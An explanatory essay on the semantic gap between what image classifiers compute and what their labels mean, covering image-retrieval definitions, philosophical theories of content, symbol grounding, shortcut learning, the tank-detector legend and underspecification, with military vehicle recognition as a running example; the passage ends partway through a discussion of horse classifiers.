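# Semantic gaps between machine representations and real-world meaning in AI classification

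## What is the semantic gap between machine representation and meaning?

The semantic gap is the mismatch between the information a machine extracts from data and what the data mean to a person in a given situation. Computer scientists use the phrase for several mismatches between two descriptions of the same thing. The sense relevant to artificial intelligence comes from research on searching image collections, and it applies wherever a program sorts inputs into categories. Such a program, called a classifier, labels an input such as a photograph with a category name such as "cat" or "truck". People interpret the name using everything they know about cats or trucks, but the classifier computed it from numbers that may not correspond to that knowledge.

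### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of small squares called pixels. In a grey image, each pixel is one number, from 0 for black to 255 for white. In a colour image, each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The cat photograph in *First Approaches for Image Classification*, a set of Seoul National University lecture notes, is 248 pixels wide and 400 high, so it consists of 248 × 400 × 3 = 297,600 numbers. A classifier has to turn all of these numbers into one word, such as "cat".

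Nobody knows how to write down the steps for classifying an image. In *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2026) contrasts the task with sorting a list of numbers, which a programmer can spell out completely. When the camera moves, every pixel in a picture of a cat changes, though the cat is the same. Comparing images pixel by pixel does not help much. The lecture shows three altered copies of a photograph, one partly covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel. All three are equally far from the original in pixel values, even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

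Developers let a model find a classification rule from examples. They collect images and label each with the name of the category that a person considers right. These labeled images form the training set. The model works from features, which are measurements computed from the pixels. A feature can be as simple as the share of orange in the picture, but modern neural networks learn their own features, and the internal numbers they compute from an image are its representation. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the training labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model by counting how often its outputs match the labels on images they held back from training.

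Krishna's lecture works through a toy case with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The model multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant. For "dog" this gives

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9

The weights for "cat" give −96.8, so "dog" scores higher. Real networks stack many such steps, with other operations in between, but they also end in one score per label. A formula then usually converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The highest value is the confidence score that a system displays next to its label ("truck, 0.94"). The calculation uses only the pixel values and the weights that training produced.

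### The definition from image retrieval

Researchers encountered the gap when they built systems to search picture collections by content instead of by caption. In *Towards intelligent image retrieval*, Eakins (2002) sorted requests to such systems into three levels. A request for pictures with yellow stars arranged in a ring is at the lowest level, one for a passenger train crossing a bridge is at the middle level, and one for pictures that illustrate pageantry is at the highest. Most requests to picture libraries were at the middle level, but nearly all systems of the time could handle only the lowest. Eakins credits the phrase "semantic gap" to earlier work by Gudivada and Raghavan.

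The definition that later authors quote is slightly older than Eakins's review. *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, 2000) defines the semantic gap as the "lack of coincidence" between what a program can get out of visual data and the interpretation those data have "for a user in a given situation". This definition makes meaning depend on who is looking and why. *Towards a Comprehensive Survey of the Semantic Gap in Visual Image Retrieval* (Enser and Sandom, 2003) lists town planners and military intelligence agents as two kinds of specialist who use aerial photographs. Both may look at the same pixels and need different things from them, so there is no single correct description for a program to extract.

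Smeulders and colleagues also define a sensory gap, which is easy to confuse with the semantic gap. It lies between an object in the world and the information in a description computed from a recording of it. Two different solid objects can produce identical flat images, for instance when the part that distinguishes them is out of sight. A sharper camera or a second viewpoint can narrow the sensory gap, but the semantic gap can remain even when the recording is perfect.

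The size of the semantic gap depends on the material. Smeulders and colleagues distinguish narrow domains, where appearance varies little and predictably (such as faces photographed from the front against a plain background), from broad ones, such as the images on the internet. They also point out that some searches are easier than they look. Finding a sunset may only require finding a large orange disc near the middle of the picture, whereas lamps vary too much in design for a similar shortcut to work. The orange disc is a cue, meaning any property of the input that a classifier uses to choose a label, whether or not that property belongs to the thing labelled. The disc works well as a cue for sunsets in a collection of holiday photographs, but poorly in one that includes pictures of fruit.

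The definition still applied after neural networks had replaced most hand-designed features. Barz and Denzler (2020) returned to it twenty years later in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*. They found almost no gap when the task is to find edited copies of one photograph, and a larger gap as what the user wants becomes more abstract.

### A ladder from pixels to meaning

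"Gap" suggests a single jump. Hare, Lewis and colleagues (2006), in *Mind the Gap*, break it into a series of levels, which they illustrate with a photograph of a wolf:

1. The raw media, in this case the image itself.
2. Descriptors, which are numbers computed from the image, such as a count of how many pixels have each colour.
3. Objects, which are combinations of descriptors that belong together as one thing but have no name yet.
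4. Names: "wolf", "snow", "road".
5. Full meaning, including how the objects relate to each other and to the world. Here it is a wolf on a road with snow at the roadside, in Yosemite National Park, on 24 January 2004.

Recognising even simple objects requires knowledge from outside the image. Eakins observes that a viewer needs experience of earlier bananas to recognise a banana, because a curved yellow region could also be part of a rubber ring. Chairs are harder, since much of what makes something a chair is not visual. A training set supplies some of this experience as labelled examples.

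Hare and colleagues divide the semantic gap into two parts, one between descriptors and names and the other between names and full meaning. Most of the automatic methods they surveyed addressed the first part, while people searching for pictures usually made requests that involved the second. A system might correctly find people and buildings in a photograph and still fail to recognise a demonstration involving police and students. Some requests concern things that no picture shows. Archive users often want a picture of the first or last time something happened. Hare and colleagues call this kind of significance "a non-visible attribute", and only accompanying text can connect it to the image.

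They admit that the ladder is a gross simplification. A machine can sometimes climb all of it, though they consider such cases rare. A robot that picks parts off a conveyor belt, for example, needs little information beyond which part is in front of it, so for this task the part's name serves as its meaning.

Computer security has its own use of the term. In network defence, it refers to the gap between a detector's alarm and what the alarm means for operations. Unusual traffic may come from an attack or a badly configured server. Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2020) apply the term to malicious software in *Mind the Gap*, which is unrelated to the paper on images with the same short title. Most malware datasets describe the form of a program's code, while analysts want to know what the program does when it runs.

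Their paper also states formally why this matters. Suppose that the true answer Y depends on the features x through some function f, plus noise ε that the features do not account for:

Y = f(x) + ε

The expected squared error of a trained model then has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + σ²

Bias is the distance between f and the average prediction of models trained on different samples of data. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Better models and more data can reduce both. The last term, σ², is the size of the noise, and it includes any error that arises because the features lack information on which the question depends. Smith and colleagues conclude that no model can overcome it. The formula is for numerical predictions, but the same limit applies to labels. A classifier cannot recover a fact that its input does not contain, although it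 can guess well when the input contains something that usually accompanies that fact.

### One pickup truck, four readings

Suppose a drone photographs a pickup truck from above. The truck is at first a fairly small patch of pixels. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite-image dataset that two US defence bodies helped to build, in which one pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. A truck five metres long and two metres wide would fill about 17 by 7 pixels. Images taken from aircraft can show more detail. *COFGA* (Dahan, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of such images, released by Israel's defence ministry, with pixels of 5 to 15 centimetres, so the same truck would be 33 to 100 pixels long.

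A model needs labelled examples to learn that a patch of an image shows a "vehicle", and xView and COFGA both provide them. xView's labellers used the class for pickup trucks when they were confident and "truck" when they were not, so two identical vehicles can have different labels because one picture was less clear. The quality check also allowed some errors, since a batch of labels could pass if three quarters of the workers' boxes matched those of experts and the workers had found 95% of what the experts found. COFGA has more detailed labels, such as an open cargo area, a spare wheel and the colour of the paint, which are all visible from the air, at least in a good picture.

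Detecting an "armed vehicle" would require new examples, because none of the 60 xView class names refers to weapons, and neither does any of COFGA's 37 labels. *RT-OVAD* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in aerial images, lists the xView names in full. Before collecting examples, a developer would have to define "armed" and decide, for instance, whether a rifle on the passenger seat counts. The developer would probably also need better recordings, because the barrel of a heavy machine gun is only a few centimetres across, which is much less than a pixel in xView and at best about one pixel in COFGA. The barrel's length might be visible, but so would the length of a pipe lying in the cargo bed. A side view or video of the gun firing would help. An overhead camera cannot capture a rifle under the roof at all, and further training on the same images will not close this sensory gap.

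The last reading is "lawful target". The law of war permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, a rule known as distinction. This reading requires information about people and their purposes: who controls the truck, what they are using it for, and whether that is still true at the moment of attack. An armed pickup might belong to an insurgent group or to the local police, or it might be escorting a food convoy, and the three could look identical from above. The photograph may hold hints, such as a flag or what is near the truck, but someone has to get the rest from other intelligence and then make a legal judgement. Smeulders and colleagues similarly proposed that systems for searching photographs draw on sources of information outside the image.

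### Three kinds of failure

Things can go wrong at different points on this climb, and it helps to keep three cases apart:

- *Wrong cue*: the model relies on something that accompanied the category in training but is not part of it. It calls a farmer's pickup armed because the armed pickups in its training images all stood on desert tracks.
- *Wrong label*: the label in the data is mistaken, badly defined or out of date, so a model that is faithful to it still errs. An annotator took pipes for gun barrels, and the model now calls trucks that carry pipes armed.
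- *Right label, wrong inference*: the output is correct but does not support the conclusion that someone draws from it. The truck does have a machine gun, an analyst concludes that it is hostile, and it belongs to the police.

Real datasets contain many cues that can mislead a classifier. Lam and colleagues note that most of the planes in xView stand on runways, and Dahan and colleagues note that a wrecked car is very likely to have other wrecked cars around it. A model that judged a car by the cars around it could do well on that label in training and testing, but then label an undamaged car as wrecked because it was parked beside a scrapyard. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

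An ordinary accuracy test can miss all three failures. It exposes a wrong cue only if the cue and the category don't coincide in some of the test images. If the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, the test counts the model's repetition of it as correct. The test can't detect a wrong inference from the output, because accuracy only compares the output with the label.

This division is a way to organize cases, not established terminology, and one incident can involve more than one of the failures. How a failure is classified also depends on the system's design. If a developer trains a model on the label "hostile vehicle" instead of "armed vehicle", the people labeling the training data have to infer hostility, and a mistake that an analyst would otherwise have made becomes a wrong label.

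## What does a classifier's output stand for?

An output can only be right or wrong if it means something. Suppose a classifier displays "tank" for a photograph of a combine harvester. Anyone who calls this a mistake assumes the output stands for tanks. But the program only computed a list of numbers, with a high number in a position that a person had labeled "tank". It is not obvious what connects that number to tanks, or why a high number for a harvester is a mistake.

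### What training optimises

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the input and label of the i-th of n training examples, θ the model's weights, and q(y | x) its score, between 0 and 1, for label y on input x. A loss function turns each disagreement with the training data into a number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gave to the label in the data, so a low score for that label produces a large loss. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

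minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ −log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The best result this can produce follows from a short calculation. Let P(y | x) be the proportion of cases in which input x has label y, in the source from which the training data came. The expected loss for that input is then

−Σ P(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(P) + D(P, q)

The model cannot change H(P), which measures how much the labels for x vary. D(P, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's scores are from the true proportions. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ideal outcome is therefore q(y | x) = P(y | x).

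Suppose annotators labelled 100 indistinguishable blurry patches, 90 as "tank" and 10 as "other". A model that gives these patches a "tank" score of 0.90 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.47 for a score of 0.99 and 0.55 for a score of 0.60. The loss is lowest at 0.90 because that is the share of these patches labelled "tank" in the training data. The score is also the probability that a tank is present only if the labels are right and the new pictures come from a similar mix.

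The formula contains inputs, labels and weights, but no term for tanks, and even the labels are only index numbers. If "tank" is category 7 and a developer renames it "harvester", training produces exactly the same weights, so whatever ties category 7 to tanks must lie outside the calculation. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, 2022) similarly describes neural networks as functions whose parameters an algorithm fits to reduce a loss, and concludes that nobody needs to attribute understanding to such a system to explain what it does.

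### Horse, or cow in the dark?

Philosophers of mind had already run into this difficulty. Causal theories of mental content hold, roughly, that a mental state is about horses because horses cause it. A detector, in a brain or a machine, might fire at horses and also at cows on dark nights. Since both animals cause it to fire, on these theories it could equally represent "horse or cow in the dark" and be right every time, whereas most people would say that it represents horses and makes mistakes about cows.

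*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) gave this puzzle its best-known form, the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "A or B" statement). Fodor was criticising Fred Dretske's theory of content, which was based on information, understood as reliable correlation. Correlations vary in strength but cannot be mistaken, and a horse detector that also responds to cows in the dark correlates better with "horse or cow in the dark" than with "horse".

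Dretske's solution was to separate the learning period from later use. During learning, a teacher makes sure that only horses set off the detector, which fixes what the detector represents. If a cow later sets it off, that is an error. Supervised machine learning works in almost the same way, so it is worth testing whether Fodor's objections apply to it.

One objection is that learning has no definite end. That may be true of a child learning a word, but developers usually freeze a classifier's weights before they release it. Fodor's main objection is harder to answer. Suppose no harvester appeared in the training pictures, and the finished model labels harvesters "tank". If one had appeared just before training ended, the model would presumably have labelled it "tank" too. Training therefore linked the label to the category "tank or harvester", so the later output is not an error.

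Fodor considers the obvious reply, that the teacher would have corrected the model, but rejects it because it makes content depend on the teacher's intentions. He wanted to explain meaning without assuming any mental states that already have it. This dependence is a serious defect in a theory of minds, but it matters much less for a tank detector, because an explanation of a tank detector can mention people. However, a classifier has several teachers, who might disagree. An annotator looking at a blurry patch might also have labelled the harvester "tank", while the developer who wrote the labelling instructions would have called that a mistake.

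### History, function and use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports no agreed account of how mental states come to stand for things. The main proposals can still be applied to a classifier, but they sometimes imply different answers about what its output stands for.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain an output's meaning by its causal history. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network trained on millions of old loan cases, each with a credit score from a human assessor. When it outputs 550 for a customer, the number is about her creditworthiness because of how the network was trained. With other training data, the same program could have become a predictor of political affiliation. They argue that nobody can find out what an output means by examining the internal computation alone.

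By the same reasoning, category 7 means "tank" because people who used the word "tank" supplied the labels. Its meaning also depends on how people used the word before the training set existed. If the labels alone fixed the meaning, no label could be wrong. When annotators mistook pipes for gun barrels, the model's "gun barrel" output would mean "gun barrel or pipe" and would be correct for both. We can call those labels mistaken only because "gun barrel" already had a meaning among people who use the term.

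A second group of theories appeals to function. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, and a state that fails to indicate horses can likewise still have the function of indicating them. In living things, natural selection is supposed to supply the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. The bacteria's evolutionary history fits both descriptions of the function.

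Training leaves the same ambiguity. If every tank in the training pictures stood at the end of fresh track marks, training would favour a response to the marks as much as a response to the tank. The developer's purpose does resolve the ambiguity, because the developer wanted to find tanks.

Ruth Millikan's version of the theory looks at the "consumers" of a signal, those who act on it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response would help the monkeys survive, namely the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake. If this applied to classifiers, the meaning of an output would depend on who uses it. The label "tank" would be right whenever there is a tank if the user is an analyst who counts vehicles. If the user is a crew that fires at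 everything with that label, it would mean something closer to "tank that we should attack", and it would be false of a tank outside a museum. Most people would say that the label was right and the crew drew the wrong conclusion, which assumes that "tank" keeps its ordinary meaning whatever the crew does with it.

Fodor later tried to explain meaning without appealing to functions. On his asymmetric dependence theory, a thought that both dogs and foxes can trigger is about dogs if foxes can trigger it only because dogs can, while dogs would still trigger it if foxes did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that dogs trigger the thought only through some sensory pattern, so by the theory's own test the thought may be about the pattern. This objection seems especially damaging for classifiers. Tanks affect a classifier only through pixels, so its output would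 then be about arrangements of pixels.

The remaining answer is that the users' practice determines what the output stands for. Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes a coin tester in an American drinks machine. It goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, and sometimes when someone inserts a worthless metal disc. Its owner then moves it to Panama, where quarter-balboa coins had the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. The mechanism does not change, but accepting a quarter-balboa, which used to be a mistake, is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. For Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, own and use the device make it a quarter detector. He thinks much the same holds for human minds. Fodor denies this, but Dennett expects his opponents to agree with him about the coin tester.

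This fits classifiers best, in my reading of the evidence no single account needs to win for that to matter.

If a company sold its tank detector to a farm business that wanted to count harvesters, different outputs would count as errors, even though the weights stayed the same.

### Was it ever a stop sign detector?

Cappelen and Dever also consider the possibility that a classifier's output has no meaning. Suppose a network blinks a light when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Perhaps the blinking is not about stop signs, and people should just treat it as evidence that one is there, as they treat smoke as evidence of fire.

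They reply that nobody knows what the blinking is evidence of. The network was trained on one pile of photographs with stop signs and another without. It learned to respond to some property, which they call S, that most photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S may be too complicated for any human language to express. If training involves some randomness, two networks trained on the same piles can sort new photographs differently, so they need not share an S.

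An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to change a model's output. People usually say that the network misclassifies the altered picture. Cappelen and Dever point out that this is true only if the network was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting S, the altered picture shows only that S and stop signs don't always occur together.

They do not consider their argument conclusive, and part of it seems too strong. They see little reason to expect S to accompany stop signs in new photographs, but a test on held-back photographs does give such a reason if the new ones come from the same source. The test gives much less reassurance when conditions change or someone deliberately alters the scene.

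### Does training on images supply the missing link?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from people's interpretation of them, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every unknown word is defined only by more unknown words. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to representations built from sensory input, including ones that pick out the features shared by a category's members. He expected neural networks to be good at this, so an image classifier seems to fit his proposal.

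In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that sensory input is not enough for referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the world. Linking a word to an image representation connects two representations but doesn't explain how either connects to the world. In a post written after the paper's journal publication in 2026, they give two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. They argue that a language model trained only on text might meet both conditions, while a model that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels.

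An image classifier plausibly meets the first condition, since tanks affect the light that reaches the camera. Whether it meets the second is less clear. Training selects states that help match the labels, so it selects for information about what annotators wrote. It selects for information about tanks only to the extent that the labels correctly indicated which images showed tanks.

Vision-language models learn from images paired with captions instead of single labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one method in which the model learns to predict whether an image and a text were paired in the training data. Captions give the model far more connections between words and pictures, but its training objective still refers only to the data.

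Other researchers are more optimistic about such connections. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) traces how links between words and perceptual input form inside models, first in a small artificial setting and then with dialogues about images. It concludes that grounding can emerge from training. This is good evidence for grounding in Harnad's sense, though Coelho Mollo and Millière would still ask what connects the perceptual input to the world.

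Another argument is that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, so text alone can supply much of it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) attributes this view to Piantadosi and Hill. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that structure shared by image and text models could solve the grounding problem. But indefinitely many networks of representations can be coherent, an objection Coelho Mollo and Millière raise against purely relational accounts. Something outside the network has to determine which one fits the actual world.

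Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution has critics too. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of such grounding if it is not evidence of understanding. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on their post, objects that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. He argues that a human judges the success in both cases.

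Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's content is "alien", because the model may track features that help it succeed but don't match the categories people use. Property S could be content of this kind. A network might then be right or wrong by its own standard, but this would be of little use to someone trying to find tanks.

### Who sets the standard

If a classifier labels a burnt-out hull "tank", the output is correct for someone making an inventory of wrecks and wrong for someone counting tanks that can still fight. The pixels and the weights are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide whether the hull is a tank before anyone can count the classifier's errors. If the output's meaning comes from its causal history, it depends on the people who chose the labels and the language they spoke; if it comes from its function, it depends on the people who commissioned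 the system or act on its output. Even someone who treats the output only as evidence has to say what it is evidence of.

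## Why do classifiers learn cues that do not carry the meaning?

Even if a developer defines "tank" precisely and annotators label every picture correctly, the trained model may respond to something other than tanks, because training favours any cue that helps to reproduce the labels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks share this cause, which they call shortcut learning.

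### How a shortcut forms

A simple demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these images did well on new ones that followed the same pattern. On images that broke the pattern, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position rather than their shape.

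A shortcut like this depends on a cue that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. Position was one such cue, and size was another. The moons were smaller than the stars, so a model could have told them apart by counting white pixels. Nothing in the images or labels indicated that the developers wanted the model to classify by shape.

The cue also has to be easier to learn than the intended property, and which is easier depends on the model. The network in this experiment was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so it could readily use position. Geirhos and colleagues note that using a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have prevented the shortcut.

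An ordinary accuracy test usually misses the problem because developers normally split one set of images at random into training and test sets, and both contain the same coincidences. The failure appears only on images that break the pattern, which the model may not encounter until people are already using it.

Animals also rely on unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a colleague's account of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint.

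Collecting more data does not necessarily help, since many shortcuts rely on real correlations. Cows usually stand on grass, so most photographs in a larger collection would still show cows on grass.

### Tanks on cloudy days

Even a model that makes the best possible use of its training data can learn cues that do not carry the meaning, as a calculation shows. Suppose half of the training images show tanks. The sky is cloudy in 90% of the tank images and sunny in 90% of the others. The model can also use the shape of whatever is in the picture, but the images are noisy, so shape indicates the right answer only 85% of the time, whatever the sky looks like.

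Log-odds are a convenient way to combine the two cues. The log-odds of a tank are the natural logarithm of the probability that there is one, divided by the probability that there is not. They are zero when both are equally likely, as they are here before the model uses any cue. A cloudy sky adds

ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

and a tank-like shape adds

ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

A sunny sky or a different shape subtracts the same amount. The model's label is "tank" when the total is above zero. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.73, the sky always decides the label, and shape only changes the score:

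| Sky and shape | Share of training images | Label | Score for that label | Correct in training | Correct once weather is unrelated to tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, tank-like | 39% | tank | 0.98 | 98% | 85% |
| Cloudy, not tank-like | 11% | tank | 0.61 | 61% | 15% |
| Sunny, tank-like | 11% | no tank | 0.61 | 61% | 15% |
| Sunny, not tank-like | 39% | no tank | 0.98 | 98% | 85% |

A model that uses both sky and shape classifies 90% of the training images correctly, the same as a model that uses only the sky. But its average loss is lower, at 0.22 compared with 0.33 for the sky alone and 0.42 for shape alone, so training favours the model that uses both cues.

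If the weather is then unrelated to the presence of tanks, the accuracy of a model that uses only weather falls to 50%, the same as guessing at random. A model that used only shape would still be right 85% of the time. But a developer who compared the two on held-back images would see 90% accuracy for the weather model and 85% for the shape model, and would probably discard the shape model.

Small differences in the data can change this outcome. If the weather had matched the label in 84% of the training images instead of 90%, shape would have outweighed it, and the model would have been right 85% of the time in any weather. A second real cue would also have helped. If track marks had independently indicated the right answer 75% of the time, shape and tracks together (1.73 + 1.10) would have outweighed the weather. Accuracy would have been 93% in training and 80% once the weather was unrelated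 to the label.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural because the most accurate model for the training data has to use the misleading cue, so better optimisation will not remove the failure. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for a class of regression models, in which relying on such a cue can lower the error on data like the training data.

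### The army's tank detector

For decades, people have told a story much like this calculation. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly classified every photograph held back from training, then failed completely on a new set. Someone noticed that the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

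The tank story is probably untrue. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud. In others, the network had to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood ones, and it relied on the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. No version leads back to a report of the experiment.

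The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus published an influential version of the tank story in 1992. Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that they called the story a "legend" in their paper and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book that year, without the word "legend".

The likeliest origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin had said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only be telling bright from dim. There is no sign that anyone ever confirmed his suspicion.

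The essay suggests Fredkin had heard about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their project also tried removing overall brightness from images, which would have prevented the failure in the story.

The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger today. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images at random, and they tend to start from a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs. A modern tank detector is therefore unlikely to depend on brightness alone. This seems right, but many of the cues in documented cases are subtler than brightness, and the usual precautions do not remove them.

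### Simple cues can beat better ones

In the tank calculation, the sky was the more accurate cue, but networks sometimes rely on a less accurate cue because it is simpler. Standard training tends to find simple rules. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias and often credit it with helping networks work well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set out to show its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

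One way to measure how simple a cue is is to count the straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. Suppose a cue is a single number. If it is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other, one cut at zero separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts, so the cue is more complex even though it separates the classes just as accurately.

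The researchers trained four standard networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. All four networks reached 100% accuracy. To see which half of the image the networks used, the researchers shuffled either the digits or the photographs at random among the images. Shuffling the photographs did not change accuracy, but shuffling the digits lowered it to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the networks could learn from the photographs but did not when the digits were available.

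A further experiment used artificial data with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several complex cues that were always right. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it relied on it exclusively, which lowered their accuracy to about 95% even on test data from the same source as the training data.

Shah and colleagues also prove that training a network with a single hidden layer can produce this result. The weights on the simple cue grow, while those on the complex cue hardly move from their random starting values. Geirhos and colleagues offer the intuition that once a simple cue predicts the labels well, learning anything else would do little to reduce the usual loss function.

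It is less certain how much of this applies to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. A grey sky is presumably simpler than the outline of a tank, and surface texture may be simpler than shape, but the straight pieces are hard to count in either case.

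### Equal scores, different models

Suppose every tank image is cloudy, every other image is sunny, and all the tanks are in plain view. A model that uses only the sky and a model that uses only shape would both score 100%. Nothing in the training data favors one over the other, so which one training produces may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

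The paper illustrates the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. If time is in days, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. Yet if the epidemic runs its course, the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only about 5%.

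To see whether image classifiers have the same problem, they trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

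Any two copies also disagreed on about 25% of the ordinary images in a set of 113 categories, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same categories in unusual positions and settings. Disagreement was higher on ObjectNet partly because the copies made more errors there, with an average accuracy of 26%.

In a medical example, the researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable scores on each familiar camera but differed clearly on the new one. Only 287 images came from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007).

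In the tank calculation, every model that fits the training data as well as possible fails in the same way. With underspecification, some such models may be fine, but the developer needs a further test to find out which.

### Cows, huskies and horses

A popular example of a shortcut is the cow on the beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs to a commercial image recogniser. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top five labels included "cow", with a score of 0.99. For cows by the sea, the top five included "beach" and "water" but not "cow". Three photographs cannot establish much, and the paper's main experiment is better evidence.

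The study used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. The background at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest was wrong on 19% of pictures taken there on other days. It was wrong on 41% of pictures from nine new locations in the same region, although the mix of species was similar overall.

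Cropping the pictures to the animals, which removed most of the background, lowered the error rate to 8% at the familiar locations and 20% at the new ones. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, so background is probably not the whole explanation.

Another popular example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built it to be faulty for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), to find out whether people would notice. They chose 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions. Once participants also saw which parts of the images had influenced it, their trust dropped substantially and almost all of them identified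 the snow. The experiment is evidence about how people judge classifiers, but it did not measure how often such faults arise by accident.

The horse photographs are a real example of an accidental cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used test collection of 9,963 images. One was a deep neural network, and the other used an older method based on hand-designed features. They had almost the same average precision for horses (81.6% and 80.5%), which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above the rest.

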